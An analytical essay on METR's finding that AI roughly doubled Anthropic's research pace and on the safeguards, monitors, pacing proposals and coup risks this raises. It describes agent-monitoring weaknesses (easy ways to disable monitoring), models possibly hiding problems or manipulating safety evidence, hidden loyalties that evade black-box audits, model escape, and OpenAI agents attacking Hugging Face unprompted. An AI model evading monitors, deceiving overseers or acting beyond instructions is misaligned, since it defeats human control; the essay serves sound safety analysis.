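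To attribute the change to AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Rodriguez suggests hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, but these cannot explain why the faster pace continued. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the change came at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was very unsure of this figure.

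If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), so AI would not have doubled the pace even though it has doubled over time. The August claim about how fast research would move without AI could therefore be correct without settling whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which concerns a change in pace over time.

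Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom contributed entirely by itself, although there were signs that this would soon change. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the result.

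### Why staff feel twelve times as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express gives half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

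Even if every answer were accurate, 12 and 1.9 could both be right. The following calculation is an illustration and not METR's method. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. A job that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days for the unchanged half and a little over four for the rest, or about 54 in all. The whole job is therefore about 1.85 times as fast:

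overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share of work sped up ÷ 12)

| Share of the work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.85 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

If half of the work stays as slow as before, speeding up the other half can never double the overall pace. Even a 100-fold speed-up of that half would raise the total only from 1.85 to 1.98, whereas extending the original speed-up to three-quarters of the work would raise it to 3.2. A developer that wants early warning should therefore watch which tasks AI still cannot speed up. If the slow tasks are waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which results to trust, faster coding will soon stop helping. If AI learns to speed up those tasks too, the pace could rise abruptly even though its speed at coding has hardly changed.

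The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually do more of whatever has become quicker to do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared software as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

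Thomas Kwa, in an analysis published by METR in July 2026, tried to work out how much more research the eightfold increase in lines of code could represent. The answer depends on how much faster coding has become and how well extra code can substitute for other work. In Kwa's model, if extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become at least 23 times as fast, whereas a much smaller speed-up would be enough if it is a good one.

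These two possibilities have similar consequences for research. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. In a simple model where coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, an elasticity of 0.5 means that coding must be about 23 times as fast to explain eight times as much code, and the researcher gets about 2.7 times as much done. With an elasticity of 2, coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, and the researcher gets about 2.9 times as much done. This helps explain why Kwa still infers that researchers have become more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagree with him.

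The model assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code, so it overstates the gain if much of the extra code is padding. Even a correct estimate would apply only to researchers' output, which has to be combined with computing power to produce progress in capabilities.

Honest survey answers can also mislead. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, because that can differ from how much faster they work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in minutes instead of days, but without AI they might never have built it. Counting the saved days as extra research would exaggerate AI's contribution.

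A controlled trial avoids some of these problems, but it tends to underestimate the speedup instead. When METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, the results systematically excluded tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably some of the keenest users. METR therefore treated its estimate as a likely lower bound. As AI improves, it gets harder to recruit people who will work without it, so a developer cannot rely on such trials to correct its surveys.

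### How solid is the doubling?

METR's estimate held up fairly well when METR changed the statistical method, the set of tests or the models included. Most versions gave a result near 2, according to Rodriguez, but the full range was 1.1 to 2.9 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores could include a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to produce a sudden gain that does not repeat. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores had been rising by 14 points a year and then rose by 27 in one year, about 1.9 times as fast. If seven of those 27 points were a one-off gain from the larger run, the remaining 20 would be about 1.4 times the earlier rate. Ord's estimate from the real scores is also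 about 1.4.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the main public evidence for METR's conclusion, but not METR's main reason for it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and says that this hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but outsiders cannot test it. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the public version "is missing too much", and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

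Later models can partly test Ord's explanation. If the jump was a one-off, new models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos, but that the newer internal models are not. Those internal models make a persistently faster pace more likely, though three models over a few months cannot establish a long-term trend.

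The acceleration also looks smaller, at about 1.4 times the earlier rate, when METR includes models from all developers. This matches Ord's figure only by coincidence, since the two corrections address different problems. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals after a slow start, or its models might be less closely tuned to the tests, so that the scores understate them. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

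All these figures concern tasks whose answers are easy to check. Research also involves choosing questions and interpreting confusing results, and METR is less certain how much AI has accelerated progress on such work. Its index might therefore exaggerate the overall gain, but it could also miss real gains. Scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

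METR's baseline makes the result more worrying when judged against the February threshold. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which came after the industry-wide acceleration that Epoch found. If Anthropic's progress had followed the industry's, its current pace would be about 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.6, times as fast as before April 2024. Even Ord's lower estimate would give about 2.7. Both figures are rough, since Epoch's comparison starts only around 2022 and Anthropic may not have followed the industry's path. They also include the earlier acceleration, which AI may have done little to cause. Still, the figures suggest that the case against Anthropic having crossed its original threshold depended more on the cause of the speed-up than on its size.

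### How the argument ended

METR also compared the August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had written that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

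The published statement was accurate but misleading. Someone who reads "less than a factor of 2" may imagine 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold. If the uncertainty was similar to that in METR's later estimate, an estimate of 1.97 meant that the true figure was about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Anthropic should have given the number and its uncertainty, or at least said that the result was too close to call. METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold describes that evidence better.

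Outsiders had little chance of correcting the impression. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who specialises in these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. After reading METR's assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

In February, Anthropic described its progress as roughly steady, but METR later dated the change of pace to around October 2025, four months earlier. The mistake is understandable because a change that recent is hard to detect. If scores had been rising by 14 points a year and the rate then doubled, a model released four months later would be less than five points above the old trend. Epoch's confidence interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time, is almost seven points wide. A developer would need several more models to distinguish a new trend from noise, and by then the faster research would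 have been under way for months.

Anthropic's threshold allows for this delay because it applies when the company observes or expects the doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

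Anthropic answered the question about its policy on 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares to the public. It based its finding that it had met the threshold on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic can therefore still maintain that its current models had not crossed the line by themselves. The non-contribution argument still fails, however, because it no longer holds once the company expects the doubling. Anthropic now has to argue that its safeguards can keep AI-driven research safe at the speed it expects.

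## What would make fast, AI-driven research safe enough?

A mitigation argument for AI-driven research has to show that when faster progress makes dangers arrive sooner, the safeguards against them will be ready in time. This is harder than making a mitigation argument about misuse. A filter can block questions about pathogens and let other requests through, but the experiments that speed up AI progress are the ones the developer wants to run.

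*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company already has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes to use it for safety research and for defences against dangerous AI. A safeguard that stopped AI from doing research would therefore also stop it from helping with safety.

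The harm is also indirect, because it comes through other threats. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. One is "adaptation lag", in which governments and safety teams fall behind the models' abilities. The other is proliferation, in which a model that can improve itself is stolen or escapes, and may then keep getting more dangerous.

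Suppose, using invented figures, that a model able to replace leading weapons specialists is 12 months away at the current pace, and that suitable safeguards take 10 months to build. The developer has two months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the model arrives after six months and the safeguards are four months late. If AI also doubles the speed of work on the safeguards, they take five months and are ready in time. But if half of that work cannot go faster, for example because it involves building secure facilities, the safeguards take 7.5 months and are still late.

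The developer therefore has to compare the speed of its protective work with that of its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this, because existing tests of ability do not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep up.

### The three claims

At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument for three claims.

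The first claim is that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic suggests security at roughly RAND's level 4, as it does for novel weapons. Only level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable hacking organisations. Stealing a model that can automate AI research might well be a top priority for a foreign government, so level 4 could be too low to support the claim.

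Anthropic would adjust the level of security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two rival states joined such a regime, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Diplomacy could reduce the security a developer needs. Clymer, Duan and colleagues expect that, without it, protecting against the most capable attackers will take years of work and measures far beyond current practice.

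The second claim is that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access get no significant help towards a catastrophe. The developer must also guard against someone secretly modifying a model, and its controls must bind even the chief executive.

The third claim is that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that for some other reason the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

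### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026. The goals are public targets rather than firm commitments. The table shows the main measures relevant to automated research, including the monitoring that Anthropic described in September.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection of internal systems against theft and tampering | Due July 2027 | Limits the harm research can lead to |
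| Isolated computer networks | Prototype built, some controls coming into use | Limits the harm, and may slow research |
| Automated attacks on the biological classifiers, to find weaknesses | Working since October 2026 | Limits the harm |
| Checks that answers come from the approved model weights | Prototype built | Watches research |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | Due January 2027 | Watches research |
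| A monitor that checks AI agents' actions before they happen | In use | Watches research, and can block single actions |
| Policy options for governments on the pace of AI development | Due January 2027 | Could slow research |

Most of these measures monitor research or limit its effects. Only the last is meant to slow research, and Anthropic may instead publish its reasons for deciding against a proposal.

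Anthropic's safety measures may not be ready in time. The company thought its models might be able to automate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, the central records and the stronger security were still unfinished. That finding was about expected progress, so the measures could still be ready before the models that require them. But if progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year used to.

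Isolated networks show why strong security is difficult. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but it had not put the same effort into the matching physical security.

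The automated attacks have gone better. Anthropic compared its automated attack system with the people in its bounty programme on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. This is strong evidence that Anthropic can now find weaknesses faster, but the comparison left out AISI, the company's best source of new jailbreaks. An attacker with a similar system could also search just as quickly.

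### Thirty thousand agents

In September, Anthropic published figures on the AI agents that do its research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked a little over 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

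A second system looks for problems after they occur, including ones that develop gradually across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it checks 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read about one transcript in every one to two million.

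The numbers show that the monitoring is large-scale, but not how much it misses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of the billion decisions were seriously harmful. A monitor that caught 90 of them would be far safer than one that caught 50, but the published block rate would be almost the same, since nearly all of the 21,000 blocked actions would be false alarms or minor mistakes. A reviewer would need to know how often the monitor catches harmful actions that staff plant as a test. The reviewer should also ask about agents on other platforms, since Anthropic's biological filters failed for eleven months on platforms that nobody had thought to check.

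Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. One week of data is not enough to tell whether safety is falling behind. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, which is useful because a share that fell over several months while progress accelerated would be a reason for concern.

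### Can AI check AI?

Anthropic needs AI to do most of its checking, because no human team could read 50 million transcripts a week. But Anthropic warns in its own policy that by this stage AI systems may have manipulated the key evidence. Clymer, Duan and colleagues are stricter and think developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

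Some AI-produced evidence is easy for people to confirm. If an AI system finds a jailbreak, a person can test it. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to confirm. For example, Anthropic used to check samples of its training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. The check was meant to find serious problems that Claude could detect. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing.

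This was a reasonable way to save effort if Claude is honest and good at the task, but the result would look the same if Claude were hiding a problem. The developer could check for this by planting known problems in the data, or by having people examine a random sample. The prototype that links each answer to a set of weights can reveal that someone has swapped or altered the model, but not whether the approved model's answer is true.

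### The workshop's minimum

Clymer, Duan and their co-authors, who include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, based their proposals on a two-day workshop. The 20 experts at the workshop came from several countries and agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.

A developer reaches the first threshold when going without AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the workshop recommends that developers:

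- thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, even if AI does the work
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

If output is proportional to the number of staff, AI reaches the threshold when it doubles their productivity, since removing it would then halve output. The actual threshold is probably lower, because losing half the staff would leave more computing power for each remaining person, so output would fall by less than half. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had typically doubled their productivity. They may have exaggerated, but the company had very probably crossed the threshold by the autumn. Its monitor partly meets the second recommendation. The first is harder to assess from outside, and Anthropic's central records, which should help with it,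 are not finished.

The second threshold is much higher. AI agents cross it if they can quickly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and the help of only a handful of people with general technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never cross this threshold. Before it does, they want developers to:

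- quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only inside the company
- have enough security to stop AI systems, insiders and very well-resourced hackers from taking critical software.

They add that governments may need new legal powers to act on such warnings. None of the four recommendations limits the speed of research, so a developer could follow all of them and still progress faster than a government can respond. The workshop estimated that most of the measures need more than two years of preparation. It published its proposals in 2025, so a developer that started then would finish in 2027 at the earliest.

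### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

In OpenAI's framework, a model is High for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The main requirement for a High model is stronger security. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

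OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase could allow much more acceleration than Anthropic's, where a doubling can be enough. But OpenAI's rule has a clearer consequence, because it requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind puts most weight on security. In the September 2025 version of its framework, it recommends roughly RAND's security level 3 once models have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. It also wants a safety case before such models are used at large scale inside the company. This emphasis fits the danger the company described earlier that year, that someone might misuse these models to obtain or spread other powerful AI unsafely.

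OpenAI's public statements go further than its thresholds. In September 2026, the company admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately protect.

It also published evidence on the effects of restricting one model. In August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of that work to other models, whose increased use offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting a dangerous model can reduce the risk from that model, but it may do little to slow research overall.

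### Slowing down on purpose

A developer can also slow its research to allow time to finish the safeguards. In the earlier example, the safeguards needed 7.5 months and the dangerous model was six months away. Slowing progress from 2 to 1.6 times the old pace would put the model 7.5 months away too. The delay helps only if work on the safeguards continues at full speed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to do this because AI had begun to progress much faster by helping to build its successors, and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough for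 researchers to learn from their failures.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei stressed that "pacing" does not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the call.

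Anthropic's formal commitments are narrower. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither condition is likely to be met, because OpenAI is close behind and there is no agreed way to judge competitors' safeguards.

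Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In a newsletter about the article, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. He is right that evaluators' access alone can't slow a company down, but it can help others decide when to act, as METR's measurements at Anthropic did.

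Competition also puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all benefit from restraint but are each tempted to go ahead. Amodei wants the American government to permit coordination that competition law might otherwise forbid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

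Governments may not want a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the plan is inconsistent because it asks America to slow down while using chip export controls to widen America's lead over China. The article draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race. The model suggests that when the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up, the race ends if the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than if its chip supply shrinks. By this reasoning, giving China evidence of dangerous incidents would do more good than restricting its chips.

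The same article raises a practical objection that is harder to answer. Nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions, whereas satellites can count missiles. Evaluators inside the company can see much more, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was still too uncertain to enforce a limit of, say, 1.5 times the old pace. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but they would also restrict safety research unless it were exempt.

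Amodei's call has not visibly slowed Anthropic. METR continued its assessment for almost seven weeks after the essay and still found the faster pace. This is only weak evidence against his sincerity, because models finished in that period were already in development. But it means Anthropic can't yet count slowing down among the measures that reduce its risk.

In his November reply to METR, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic would soon describe new safety and security measures. He also defended withholding details of what was driving the acceleration, arguing in part that they could help others go faster. Withholding them may limit the spread of dangerous methods, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

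Amodei's second essay sets out principles for new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A legal speed limit would answer part of Karpf's objection, because a government could punish a company that broke it. Lawmakers would still have to define the speed they were limiting and find a way to measure it.

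## How could a developer show that its systems do not help a few people seize power?

A developer's argument would have to cover its own executives and the governments that buy its systems. Neither group needs a jailbreak or stolen weights, because they already control the models or can demand access to them. Anthropic has published parts of such an argument across its work on automated research, misaligned models and security.

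Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They worry that company executives, heads of state or military officials could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Their account assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they considered far beyond the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

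### Three routes to power

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall or resign, and workers can strike. AI could weaken this check in three ways.

With *open loyalty*, AI systems replace these people and obey one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry because of tensions with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but aren't taught which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Similar systems in the civil service could help a president spy on critics and take them to court.

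A model with a *hidden loyalty* appears to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys. The army would test these systems before using them, but by then they might be very good at passing tests.

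With *exclusive access*, a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to win elections, find legal loopholes, break into military systems, or design and build weapons in secret. Secret weapons would work even against an army that uses no AI, so a developer can't dismiss the whole threat because soldiers are still human.

These routes reinforce each other. Exclusive access to the best research model makes it easier to give a model a loyalty that outsiders cannot find. That model can then give its full help to whoever it is loyal to while doing poor work for everyone else.

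The account relies mostly on imagined scenarios. It has some historical support, since coup plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. But a coup that needs almost no human supporters would be new, and it is hard to say how likely one is.

### Where the threat appears in companies' policies

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework has a separate threshold for the seizure of power. Anthropic's policy mentions, under automated research, that fast progress in energy, robotics, weapons or AI could disrupt the global balance of power. For now, the company tests only for the automation of AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

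In its February Risk Report, Anthropic gave the example of an authoritarian regime that gets far ahead of the rest of the world in AI. The chapter on automated research has no example in which the developer's own leaders or an elected government misuse the technology.

Anthropic's recommended safeguards do cover company leaders. To make the argument about insiders that Anthropic recommends at this threshold, a developer would probably need internal rules on how staff may use the models, and controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit itself to such controls. Its own plan relies on using AI to search the central records of AI development for suspicious behaviour by people as well as models.

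Anthropic has now met the threshold, so by its own standard it should be able to make this argument, but the records are not due until January 2027.

The threshold for automated research is also a poor way to decide when this threat needs attention. A government could use much weaker models to monitor its opponents or enforce laws selectively. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. METR objected that the February argument overlooked large speed-ups short of full automation. That objection also applies here, because a company could pull far ahead of everyone else while it still employed human researchers.

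Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats partly support a separate threshold. Anthropic prioritizes threats that could do great damage, are fairly likely, involve a clear role for AI and fit with historical experience. Coups meet the historical criterion, since Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. But they are rare in mature democracies such as the United States, where Anthropic is based. A threshold would also need something that evaluators can measure, and it is hard to say what that would be for this threat.

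### The two arguments for each route

The table shows what a developer could try to argue.

| Route | The systems do not add to the risk | Safeguards contain the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | They cannot replace soldiers or officials, or no institution uses them that way | They refuse illegal orders, and no single person commands enough of them |
| Hidden loyalty | Nobody could plant a loyalty without colleagues noticing | Several people must approve changes to training, and independent auditors check the data and the model |
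| Exclusive access | Insiders' models are hardly better than those available to rivals or the public | Nobody, including the chief executive, can use the best models without approval and a record |

Of these non-contribution arguments, Anthropic has made only the one about capability at any length. Its February finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research was reasonable evidence that the company was not about to overtake every government. The finding was much weaker evidence about open loyalty, because the tests covered software engineering and AI research, not surveillance, persuasion or political strategy.

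The capability argument has also become weaker. OpenAI's Astra managed a browser attack in tests, so a developer can no longer rule out the hacking route by saying that models are bad at hacking. Taking control of an army's weapons would still be far harder than that attack.

For open loyalty, a developer could instead base its argument on how institutions use its systems. As long as people still do the essential work in the army and the civil service, they can refuse to take part in a coup. Contracts and usage records could help show that people still do this work, although a developer may see little of what happens on isolated government networks.

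For hidden loyalties, the best argument that a system does not add to the risk used to be that too many people would notice. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent model secretly, because people would have to do a lot of technical work. This argument is getting weaker as Claude takes over more of Anthropic's research, because a plot is easier to hide when fewer people see the work. Mowshowitz infers from the August Risk Report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

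### How big is the insiders' lead?

A developer could address the concern about exclusive access by showing that its private models are only slightly better than public ones. Model 2, the internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release, is a useful test case for this argument.

According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Anthropic's next best model on the company's index of general capability, which is about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%.

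The developer should report its lead on the skills that matter for seizing power, as well as on general tests. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic focused on making Model 2 useful for internal work and neglected some general skills. If so, the general index understates the advantage Model 2 gives insiders.

A lead also grows when progress speeds up. If a company always keeps its best model private for three months, its insiders are three months of progress ahead of the public. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, the same delay puts them ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. A safety argument based on a small lead can therefore fail even if the company's release policy stays the same.

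Wide access could narrow the gap, but companies have good reasons to limit it. Anthropic released one model in two forms, and the one for general use, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The public gets much of the model's help with writing and planning, but not some of the hacking ability that could matter in a coup. Releasing Fable 5 therefore supports an argument about access to political advice more than one about access to cyberweapons.

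### Rules, logs and approvals

A mitigation argument could begin with rules for the models. Forethought wants developers to train them to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security, and to refuse to plant loyalties in other models. Testers can check this without putting anyone at risk by inventing scenarios, such as one in which a president orders an AI-run agency to ignore a court, and seeing whether the model obeys.

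Rules that cover every case are harder to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what is legal, and the model may not have enough information to decide between them. Planting a hidden loyalty in a model might not be illegal. Much of the work behind a seizure of power also looks like ordinary lobbying, campaigning or security research. A single conversation may seem harmless, so reviewers need to look for patterns across many conversations and know the user's job.

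Anthropic already monitors its internal models on a large scale, but mainly to catch misbehaving AI. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Anthropic's coding tool made for more than 90% of employees. A few employees had opted out, for example because they handled private user data. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks. This is encouraging evidence that it can catch sabotage by a model, but a model that obeys a corrupt executive may do nothing the supervisor would flag as an attack.

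The August monitoring had the same weakness. As Mowshowitz describes it, the monitors looked for models that deceived users, weakened security, sabotaged tasks, avoided observation or contributed to one of the eight ways Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could cause catastrophe. They might catch an executive who told a model to disable a security system, but probably not one who asked it for a plan to control the legislature. Anthropic excluded some non-coding uses from the monitoring, though it kept records of most of them.

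Anthropic also disclosed that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. When its models were asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. This is somewhat reassuring if the threat is a model, but the people who run the system know how to turn the monitoring off.

Requiring several people to approve dangerous actions could help. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to end standing high-level access to its model weights. Staff would get temporary access only after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The plan also included an "Executive Risk Council", sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee security. These measures are sensible protection against thieves and rogue engineers, but the council may not be a reliable check on the leaders who sponsor it.

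Requiring several people to approve a request adds protection only if they decide independently. Suppose each of three people has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request. All three will approve it 0.1% of the time if they decide independently, but 10% of the time if two of them follow the third because the chief executive can dismiss them. A reviewer should therefore ask who appoints the approvers and who can remove them.

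Anthropic's security standard leaves out some insiders who may be the people able to misuse the company's best models or change them secretly, so a safety argument about the seizure of power has to include them.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports tests on small open models with a hidden loyalty that affected only a narrow set of situations. Audits that only questioned the model mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data found planted examples. A clean result from questioning a model is therefore weak evidence that it has no such loyalty. Checking the data looks more promising, but the evidence comes from small models with narrow loyalties, and someone who controlled a company's whole training process could hide the relevant data from auditors.

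Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's internals, the training data, and the training code and its change history. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of the model right after training and store copies in several safe places. If someone altered the weights later, the fingerprints would no longer match. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when it was taken, so the developer also needs to protect the data and code before and during training.

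Anthropic largely sets this possibility aside in its argument about misaligned models. In August, it rated the risk from "engineered" misalignment, which someone causes on purpose, as low and confined its main analysis to accidental misalignment. It reasoned in part that anyone who tampered with a model probably would not intend a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that a person could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. For example, an executive might want a model that protects his position in the company and end up with one that also protects it against the courts.

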